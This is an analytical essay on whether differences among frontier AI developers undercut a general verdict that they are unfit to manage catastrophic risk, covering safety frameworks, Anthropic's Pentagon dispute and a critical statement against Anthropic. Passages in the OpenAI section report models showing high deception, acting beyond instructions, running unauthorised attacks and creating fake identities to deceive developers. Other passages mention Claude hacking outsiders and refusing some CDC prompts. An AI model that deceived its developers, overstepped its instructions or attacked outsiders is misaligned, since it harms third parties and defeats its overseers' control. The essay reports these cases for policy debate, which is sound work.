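# Do safety differences among frontier AI companies defeat a general verdict that they are unfit?

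## What it means to call AI companies unfit, and which companies are meant

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are roughly ten in late 2026, nearly all American or Chinese. Several have published documents in which they warn that their models could help someone build a biological weapon. They also warn there of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. Governments have begun to regulate these risks, but each company still largely decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to train or release.

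Some critics call AI companies unfit, meaning that nobody should trust a private company to manage catastrophic AI risk on its own authority. A blanket verdict applies this judgement to all frontier developers as a class. The usual reply is that the companies differ too much for a single judgement to cover them. Whether this reply works depends on what the critic is claiming, and people who call the labs unfit make at least four different claims.

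"Private" here means non-governmental, so it includes publicly traded companies. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both went public in 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The companies

Former OpenAI employees founded **Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic does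 not release Claude as open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and alter and the developer cannot recall. Its safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

**OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the operating company and can replace directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, and almost the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI has released some smaller open-weight models but does not release the weights of its flagship models. Its safety framework is the Preparedness Framework.

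**Google DeepMind** is part of Google, which is owned by Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Google DeepMind keeps its main Gemini models closed and releases a smaller family, Gemma, with open weights. Its safety policy is the Frontier Safety Framework.

**Meta** owns Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg controls it through shares that carry extra votes. Anthropic partly borrowed this share structure, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta was once the leading American advocate of open weights, but since 2025 it has mixed open and closed releases. It published the second version of its safety framework in April 2026.

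Elon Musk founded **xAI**, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk controls more than 82% of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models and has a Risk Management Framework dated August 2025.

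**DeepSeek**, the best-known Chinese developer, belongs to the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng and his associates, and releases its models with open weights. **Alibaba** is a listed e-commerce group, and a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of the board. Its cloud division builds the Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founders and outside investors own it, and it publishes the weights of its leading models. **Moonshot**, a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, makes the open-weight Kimi models. Alibaba is one of its investors.

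**Mistral**, based in Paris, is the European company in the comparison. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started it in 2023, and it has released many of its models with open weights.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers all of these companies except Moonshot. As of 3 June 2026, the five American-owned companies had each published a safety framework and the other four had not. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had instead signed general commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, and Mistral the international commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

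### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The idea goes back to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and proposed "Responsible Scaling Policies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits that proposal as an influence. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025.

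Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, divide a complete framework into four parts. First, the company identifies risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet. Second, it decides how much risk it will accept and picks measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit. Third, it puts countermeasures in place, namely security against theft of the model and safeguards (technical measures that stop a deployed model from helping with serious harm). Fourth, it sets up governance, which determines who makes the decisions and who checks them.

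An if-then rule connects the second part to the third. If a model reaches a given capability threshold, protections of a given strength must be in place. Stelling and colleagues hold that a company that cannot achieve those protections should make a pause commitment, a promise to pause development or deployment until it can.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a simple version of the rule, with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

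On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, the upper threshold, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, that finding required stronger safeguards.

The strictness of the rule depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can also change the rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was already rewriting the framework in August 2026.

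The law now adds some outside pressure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a framework. Under both arrangements, companies still set their own thresholds, so a company that sets them too high can keep every promise in its framework and still run more risk than an outsider would accept.

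### Rankings and standards

A relative ranking orders companies by comparing them with one another, so some company always comes first, even if all of them are dreadful. An absolute standard is a level, fixed in advance, that each company either reaches or does not, so it is possible for all of them to pass or for none to.

Stelling and colleagues take their absolute standards from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Operators in these industries state a risk tolerance, which is the most risk they will accept, given as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical operator might accept no more than one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Frontier developers have mostly stated only the severity. Anthropic's compliance framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, covers harms starting at about 50 deaths in one incident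 or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are not risk tolerances because they don't include a probability.

OpenAI has itself named the older industries as a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, an "aspirational north star", and concedes that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

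In practice people shift between absolute and relative judgements. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers absolute grading scales, but anyone can rank the companies by their grades, and the Institute itself reports which companies moved up or down. Companies' own frameworks can also mix the two. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and some frameworks have a competitor-contingent clause, which lets the developer relax a requirement if rivals do not meet it. If every company had such a clause, all of them could lower their protections together while still following their own policies.

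### Four claims under one verdict

**(a) Every company falls below an absolute standard.** A single company that meets the standard would refute this claim, but differences among companies that all fail it would not, however large. The claim needs an explicit standard that a company could in principle meet. If the critic's standard includes "is not a private company", no difference between Anthropic and xAI could count against the claim, and the argument is really about the standard.

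**(b) The typical company falls below the standard.** Refuting this claim requires showing that companies in the middle of the field meet the standard. One excellent company is not enough to refute it, though that company can fairly say that the description does not apply to it.

Suppose five hypothetical developers score 60, 30, 25, 20 and 10 on a safety scale from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 70. The best scores six times as high as the worst, which makes choosing between those two easy. But all five fail, so both (a) and (b) are true.

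If the best company's score rises from 60 to 80 and the other scores stay the same, claim (a) is false. Claim (b) still holds because the middle company scores 25. The wider gap exempts only the top company. Claim (b) would fail only if at least three of the five companies scored 70 or higher.

The size of the gap between companies does not matter here. Five companies scoring between 71 and 74 would refute both claims, even though they hardly differ.

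Claim (b) also requires deciding which companies belong in the field. Adding Mistral and Moonshot, or weighting each company by how many people use its models, can shift the middle of the field even if no company changes its behaviour.

**(c) Companies that compete with one another form an unsafe system, whatever each is like.** This claim is about the system, so a critic can hold it while granting that some of the companies are careful and sincere. Differences in intentions, staff or published policy therefore don't refute it. A real difference in caution doesn't refute it either if the careful company gives up its caution once it starts losing customers, or if a less careful rival creates the danger anyway. To count against (c), a difference would have to last under commercial pressure and also lower the total risk, for instance because rivals copy the careful company or because its restraint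 keeps a dangerous capability from becoming available.

**(d) Outsiders cannot tell which company is fit.** A critic who says this can accept that one of the companies might be excellent, but thinks customers and governments would have no good way of knowing which. A difference refutes (d) only if outsiders can check it, for example when independent auditors with real access reach different findings at different companies. Differences in what the companies report about themselves are much weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

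Claims (a) and (d) often appear together, but they are harder to reconcile than they seem. If outsiders cannot tell which company is fit, it is hard to see how they could know that none is. A critic who holds both claims needs a further premise that puts the burden of proof on the company, so that when the possible harm is catastrophic, it counts as unfit until it has shown otherwise. That premise is common in the regulation of medicines and nuclear plants. Someone who rejects it can accept (d) in full and conclude only that nobody yet knows whether the companies are fit.

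## The case for judging each company on its own record

People who want to judge AI companies one at a time think the companies differ in ways that matter and that a single verdict ignores those differences. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took this position in October 2025 when he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in a public quarrel that 404 Media covered. People who hold this view don't necessarily think the industry is in good shape.

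One argument for judging each company separately is that they behave differently under similar pressures. Frontier developers sell similar products to many of the same customers and compete for the same researchers, chips and investors. If private ownership under these pressures were enough to explain recklessness, the companies should all behave alike. In early 2026 the US defense secretary told Anthropic to drop its last restrictions on military use of Claude, and added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. In that dispute the private company wanted limits and the government wanted them removed, which counts against blaming private ownership for most of the danger.

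Safety differences among privately owned AI companies don't rule out private ownership as a cause of carelessness. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some smokers never get it. Private ownership could likewise push every company towards carelessness, while the founders' values or the board's structure determine how careless each one becomes. Still, the differences suggest that something besides ownership matters, and a government might be able to require it of every company.

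A blanket verdict may also remove the reward for caution. Suppose delaying a risky model for three months would cost a company $300 million in sales. If customers, recruits and regulators favour the company for the delay, the goodwill might be worth $400 million, more than the lost sales. If they consider every AI company unfit whatever it does, the company loses $300 million and gets nothing back. Its managers may still delay out of conscience, but they will find the decision harder to justify to shareholders.

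Critics can avoid this effect by praising particular decisions while keeping their overall verdict. So the argument works against people who treat the companies as interchangeable, but is weak against someone who thinks even the best of them falls short. Defenders can also use it against campaigns, such as the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026, that target a company known for caution.

Judging each company separately also helps with policy. Governments have few people who can inspect a frontier model, so it makes sense to send them to the companies that have problems. A law that makes every developer publish a safety framework changes little at a company that already has a good one. If a government knows which company has weak security or a habit of hiding incidents, it could order that company to fix the problem.

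### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and argues that one careful company can change the others, a process he calls the "race to the top". If a company at the frontier adopts strict precautions and stays competitive, its rivals can no longer tell customers, employees or lawmakers that such precautions are impractical. Some rivals then copy them, and lawmakers can more easily impose them on the rest because a working example exists.

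Amodei says the strategy is far more effective if the company practising it is at the frontier, which is how he explains why a company that warns about AI also builds it. A careful lab two years behind the leaders would show only that a company with little to lose can take precautions. Some opponents accept parts of the theory. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's overall plan deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence" and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

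Staying at the frontier has no obvious upper limit, so almost anything that helps Anthropic keep up can count as helping safety, even if it also makes its rivals hurry.

### Calvin's charges and Amodei's answer

Amodei defended the theory in October 2026 against Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had shared a draft federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked to the press. Critics thought it would override too much state law. After Anthropic responded, Calvin wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied at length two days later, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026).

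*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's list of nine things that Anthropic had done. Four concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion in computing power, and used large amounts of that power to speed up AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

Two charges against Anthropic concern the rules it sets for itself. It dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. It was also the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which sets no binding rules for models it uses only internally.

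The other three concern Anthropic's dealings with government. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company blamed "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. After the White House announced accords on superintelligence, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin thinks the draft bill would make it enormously difficult for the executive branch to block a dangerous model.

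Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the three government matters better. He defended the two changes to its rules as necessary for flexibility. He replied that the four items about speed were ordinary business and came before *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. That answers a charge of hypocrisy, but not the worry that the spending speeds everyone up. Amodei can't easily promise to cut the spending, because his theory requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

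He then offered nine decisions of his own from the past year, which he described as commercially costly and good for safety:

- support for California's SB 53 and other state laws
- strict biological safeguards
- the delay of the Mythos-class models
- a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- the clash with the Pentagon
- support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
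- detailed safety reports on its models
- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's. But the lists don't really offset each other, since a company can make nine real sacrifices and still release a dangerous model. Amodei's list is more useful as evidence of whether Anthropic gives up money for safety when it doesn't have to. To use it this way, outsiders need to be able to tell real sacrifices from claimed ones.

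### Which choices were costly

For a safety choice to count in a company's favor, a reasonable test is that outsiders can confirm the company made it, and that someone other than the company has supplied evidence that it lost money or an advantage as a result. The choice counts for more if a rival in the same position chose differently, because a choice that every company makes may simply be good business.

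Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly passes the test. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted regulation to hold back competitors. 404 Media reported that Sacks also attacked Anthropic for pursuing AI regulation through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic therefore faced public political opposition, but complying with the law probably required little extra effort because the company already published its safety framework.

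The biological safeguards are harder to assess. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Anyone with an account can test the strictness by asking Claude harmless biology questions and counting the refusals, but lost sales are harder for outsiders to check. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) provides some outside evidence. It records that a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. This shows that strict safeguards can annoy an important customer, though the order doesn't identify which safeguard was responsible.

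Anthropic probably gave up more by withholding the Mythos-class models. Amodei says the company had them in February 2026 but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He thinks it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see the restricted release and the June launch, but the February date and the best evidence about the size of the lead come from Anthropic. In October, as Constantin notes, Anthropic reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If that is right, Anthropic's lead over this competitor in this one skill lasted about eight months, and it delayed the wider release for roughly half of that time.

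Refusing Chinese customers and giving away stock both cost money in ways that outsiders can check. But a gift of stock is weak evidence of how a company will handle a dangerous model, and export controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions required substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Outsiders may therefore credit the company for restraint it had little choice about.

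### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon meets this test best. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

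On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors not to do business with the company.

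By Anthropic's own estimate, the full penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The California court's order also records that a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns.

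Anthropic fought the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as the technology industry association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had broken the first law and had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

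The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law applied only to deliberate and deceptive subversion, not to a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

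The courts also read the facts differently. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority in Washington attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. ABC News reported that the majority also found enough evidence for the department's fear that Claude might fail it in military operations, because of the model's built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute. In Lin's case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear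 it.

In support of the government's case, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product they depend on. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling left it free to do. It is a much weaker reason to bar defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

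So the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept serious consequences to keep a limit it has set, but weaker evidence about how it will handle catastrophic risk. Neither restriction has much to do with biological weapons or loss of control, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment at around the same time.

### OpenAI shelves a model

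OpenAI has a less careful reputation than Anthropic, but it too has given up something valuable. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception in tests and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Customers would have paid for that ability, but it also makes a deceptive model more dangerous.

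Scrapping Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI at least a little. The decision came the day before the company's annual developer event, and users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, as Jackson (2026) observes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay was short. Outsiders also don't know how bad the test results were. A model that ignores its instructions might have failed commercially anyway, in which case a company with no interest in safety would have shelved it too.

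Jackson points to tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI had put the model on sale earlier that same month. OpenAI evidently has a limit on what it will release, but only OpenAI knows exactly where that limit is.

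Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company is making the decision. These views are compatible because judging each company on its record doesn't require letting any company judge itself.

### A licence for each company

Financial regulators have judged firms individually for decades. In Britain, a firm must show the Financial Conduct Authority that it is "fit and proper" before it gets permission to sell most financial services. The US government applies no such test to frontier developers, but it could adapt the British one.

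| | Financial firms in Britain | A possible version for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Competent and honest managers, sound finances, openness with the regulator | Strong security, prompt reporting of incidents, a record of keeping to its safety framework |
| Evidence | Business plans, managers' past conduct, reports by outside experts | Tests by outside evaluators, incident logs, inspection of models in internal use |
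| Refusal | The firm may not do regulated business, but can appeal to a tribunal | The company may not train models above a set level of capability |
| Withdrawal | The regulator restricts or cancels the permission | The regulator stops new training or orders a model offline |

Under this system, the firm bears the burden of proving that it is fit. The standard also doesn't depend on how other firms perform, so a regulator that judged each AI company fairly might still refuse them all.

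People who support such a licensing test already agree with the critics that a company should not manage catastrophic risk on its own authority. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any private company could earn a licence.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill has a much weaker version of the idea. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model if its safeguards were too weak, relying on an independent evaluator's findings. This power would apply to one model at a time, and the burden would fall on the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that the company would pick the evaluator.

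The government has already taken models down without published criteria or a hearing. In June 2026 the White House shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by imposing export controls on a Friday afternoon. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, officials said the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. Officials may therefore consider a company careless even when others regard it as the careful one.

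The comparison with finance is imperfect because a regulator can close a bank but can't recall open weights, so it has to decide before release for developers who publish them. The test also has limits within finance. Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland both had the British regulator's permission to operate before the crisis of 2007–08, and both needed rescue. Regulators had paid too little attention to how the banks' risks combined, and they later added rules for the financial system as a whole. Licensing AI companies one by one could also miss the dangers of competition between them.

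### Marketing and punishment

Sceptics object that restraint can be good marketing. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than a million people a day were signing up with Anthropic around the time of the Pentagon dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a share sale on the way. Sceptics suspect Anthropic of safety-washing, which means presenting a company as safer than its conduct justifies.

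Defenders can reply that motives don't matter much here. If caution attracts customers, rivals have a commercial reason to copy it, as Amodei's theory predicts. Caution also isn't always good for business. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and thinks OpenAI must have known this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

This reply works for restraint that customers can see, but not for models a company uses only internally. There, the company could skip precautions with little consequence, and few outsiders would notice. So Calvin's complaint about the lack of binding rules on internal use is more serious than his complaint about a clumsy remark after a White House announcement.

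The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a state that can judge companies individually can also punish the cautious one. Anthropic insisted on two limits and lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain. As of March 2026, no other AI company, Chinese ones included, had faced an equivalent sanction. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in and risking designation. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

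Supporters of licensing can say that Hegseth was a customer using laws about supply-chain threats to win a contract dispute, not a regulator applying a fit-and-proper test. A proper regulator would publish its criteria, buy nothing from the companies it judged, and give a company a hearing before punishing it.

Those protections would help, but they might not hold. The appeals court in Washington deferred to the government because the case involved national security, and a licensing body that cited national security could expect similar deference. General rules are safer in this respect. If Congress had banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance for every AI supplier, Hegseth would have gained nothing by replacing Anthropic with a vendor that raised no objections.

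## The case for one verdict on all of them

Critics who want one verdict on the whole industry mostly accept that the companies differ. Some defend claim (a) and say even the most careful company falls far short of what the public should demand when the possible harm is human extinction. Others defend claim (c) and say the danger comes from the race between the companies, so ranking them by safety doesn't help much.

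### How much risk is acceptable

Some of the best evidence that Anthropic falls short comes from its own staff. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. Stanciuc (2026) reported both remarks in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

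Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year. The hypothetical operator described earlier accepted one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Hubinger's estimate is about ten thousand times as high, for a disaster that would kill about eight million times as many people. It covers AI from every developer, so Anthropic would be responsible for only part of the risk. But even one hundredth of that risk would be a hundred times the operator's limit. By this standard, a company five times as careful as its rivals could still fail badly.

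The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, points out that Hubinger's number is a belief, not a measurement. The number also concerns the future. Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He worries about later systems that could become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves. Mowshowitz notes that METR also affirmed that the risk was low, though it questioned the methodology of the risk report it examined.

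Anthropic may therefore meet a fairly strict standard with the models it sells now. Its fitness depends more on what it will do with a model that isn't low risk, and it no longer promises to stop unilaterally. Critics can also point out that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have given even the best companies low grades for existential safety. Satisfying these critics would be hard, but a private company could in principle do it by refusing to build superintelligence until it had persuaded outsiders that it had a workable plan.

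### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write that Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control and leave power in too few hands. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

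The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised the statement, though in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, in its newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it said it had led the statement and reported more than 1,000 signers.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges the Center made against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

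The signers include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. AI safety researchers and the heads of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development also signed. Guillaume Verdon signed too. He founded the accelerationist movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible.

### One company or all of them?

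The statement reads as a verdict on one company because it names only Anthropic, but its preamble describes "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence. The signers single out Anthropic because it alone "portrays itself as an AI safety company" while racing.

Their verdict on Anthropic supports claim (a) only with the further premise that no rival is safer, in which case all the companies fail if Anthropic does. Anthropic's defenders tend to believe this premise, which is awkward for them because it makes a finding against Anthropic count against the other companies too.

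Some critics reject the premise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If they are right, we can infer little about less dangerous companies from Anthropic's failure.

Anthropic could be both the most careful company and the most dangerous one. Suppose a careful developer halves the chance of catastrophe from any given model, compared with a careless rival, but is further ahead, with models that are four times as dangerous before precautions. It still creates twice as much danger as the rival. If companies are judged on care, a verdict against the careful developer also applies to the careless one, but if they are judged on total danger, the careless one might pass simply because it is behind.

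The complaint about branding also gives some support to claim (d), that outsiders can't tell which company is fit. If Anthropic's reputation misleads investors and recruits, they can't use it to choose a safe company. But the signers are mostly outsiders too, and they evidently believe it hasn't misled them.

The organiser's earlier writing is closer to claim (c). In early 2026 the Center for AI Safety described a "vicious cycle" in which companies loosen their safety commitments, AI development speeds up, and the faster pace gives them a reason to loosen their commitments further. If the industry works that way, putting another company in the lead instead of Anthropic would not help much. A campaign against one company could even benefit its rivals, if customers and recruits conclude that the rivals are safer.

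### What the signers agree on

A pause campaigner and an accelerationist can't have the same safety standard in mind. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, says the signers disagree about almost everything, but all see danger in a company that has come to believe its own dominance is good for everyone.

People can easily sign the statement for different reasons because it combines complaints about racing, branding, broken pledges and lobbying. Someone who campaigns for a pause may care most about the racing, while a promoter of open weights may care most about the lobbying, since strict rules could make open weights harder to release. Their remedies also conflict, because the first wants fewer companies building frontier models and the second wants the technology spread among many, which could make the race worse.

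The range of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but it only weakly supports a blanket verdict. An accelerationist who objects to one company's dominance probably doesn't want governments to restrain all the frontier AI companies.

Some signers also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models that compete with Claude. They may still be right about Anthropic. The total of 1,000 signers is weak evidence of expert opinion, because anyone can sign through a form on the website. The published list includes AI researchers such as Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, but also novelists and pure mathematicians, who presumably know no more about Anthropic's internal practices than other outsiders.

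Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute distrusts Anthropic for a reason that many safety researchers would reject. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have misused Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Anthropic could fix everything she criticizes without getting any closer to a plan for superintelligence.

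### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic answered its critics in general terms after the share sale. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", the strategy Amodei had defended against Calvin, and that it remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center" while maximising the benefits. This is a defence of Anthropic's influence on the industry, but a company can make its rivals safer without being safe enough itself.

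Its staff had already answered the lobbying charge in October, when the draft bill leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers wanted to know how ideas the company had been advocating for months would look as a bill, so the draft put them into legal language. The draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development were still too new to turn into law.

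Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing that anyone who circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what they are asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation. However, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the company only wants convenient regulation, although complying with the law was probably easy for it.

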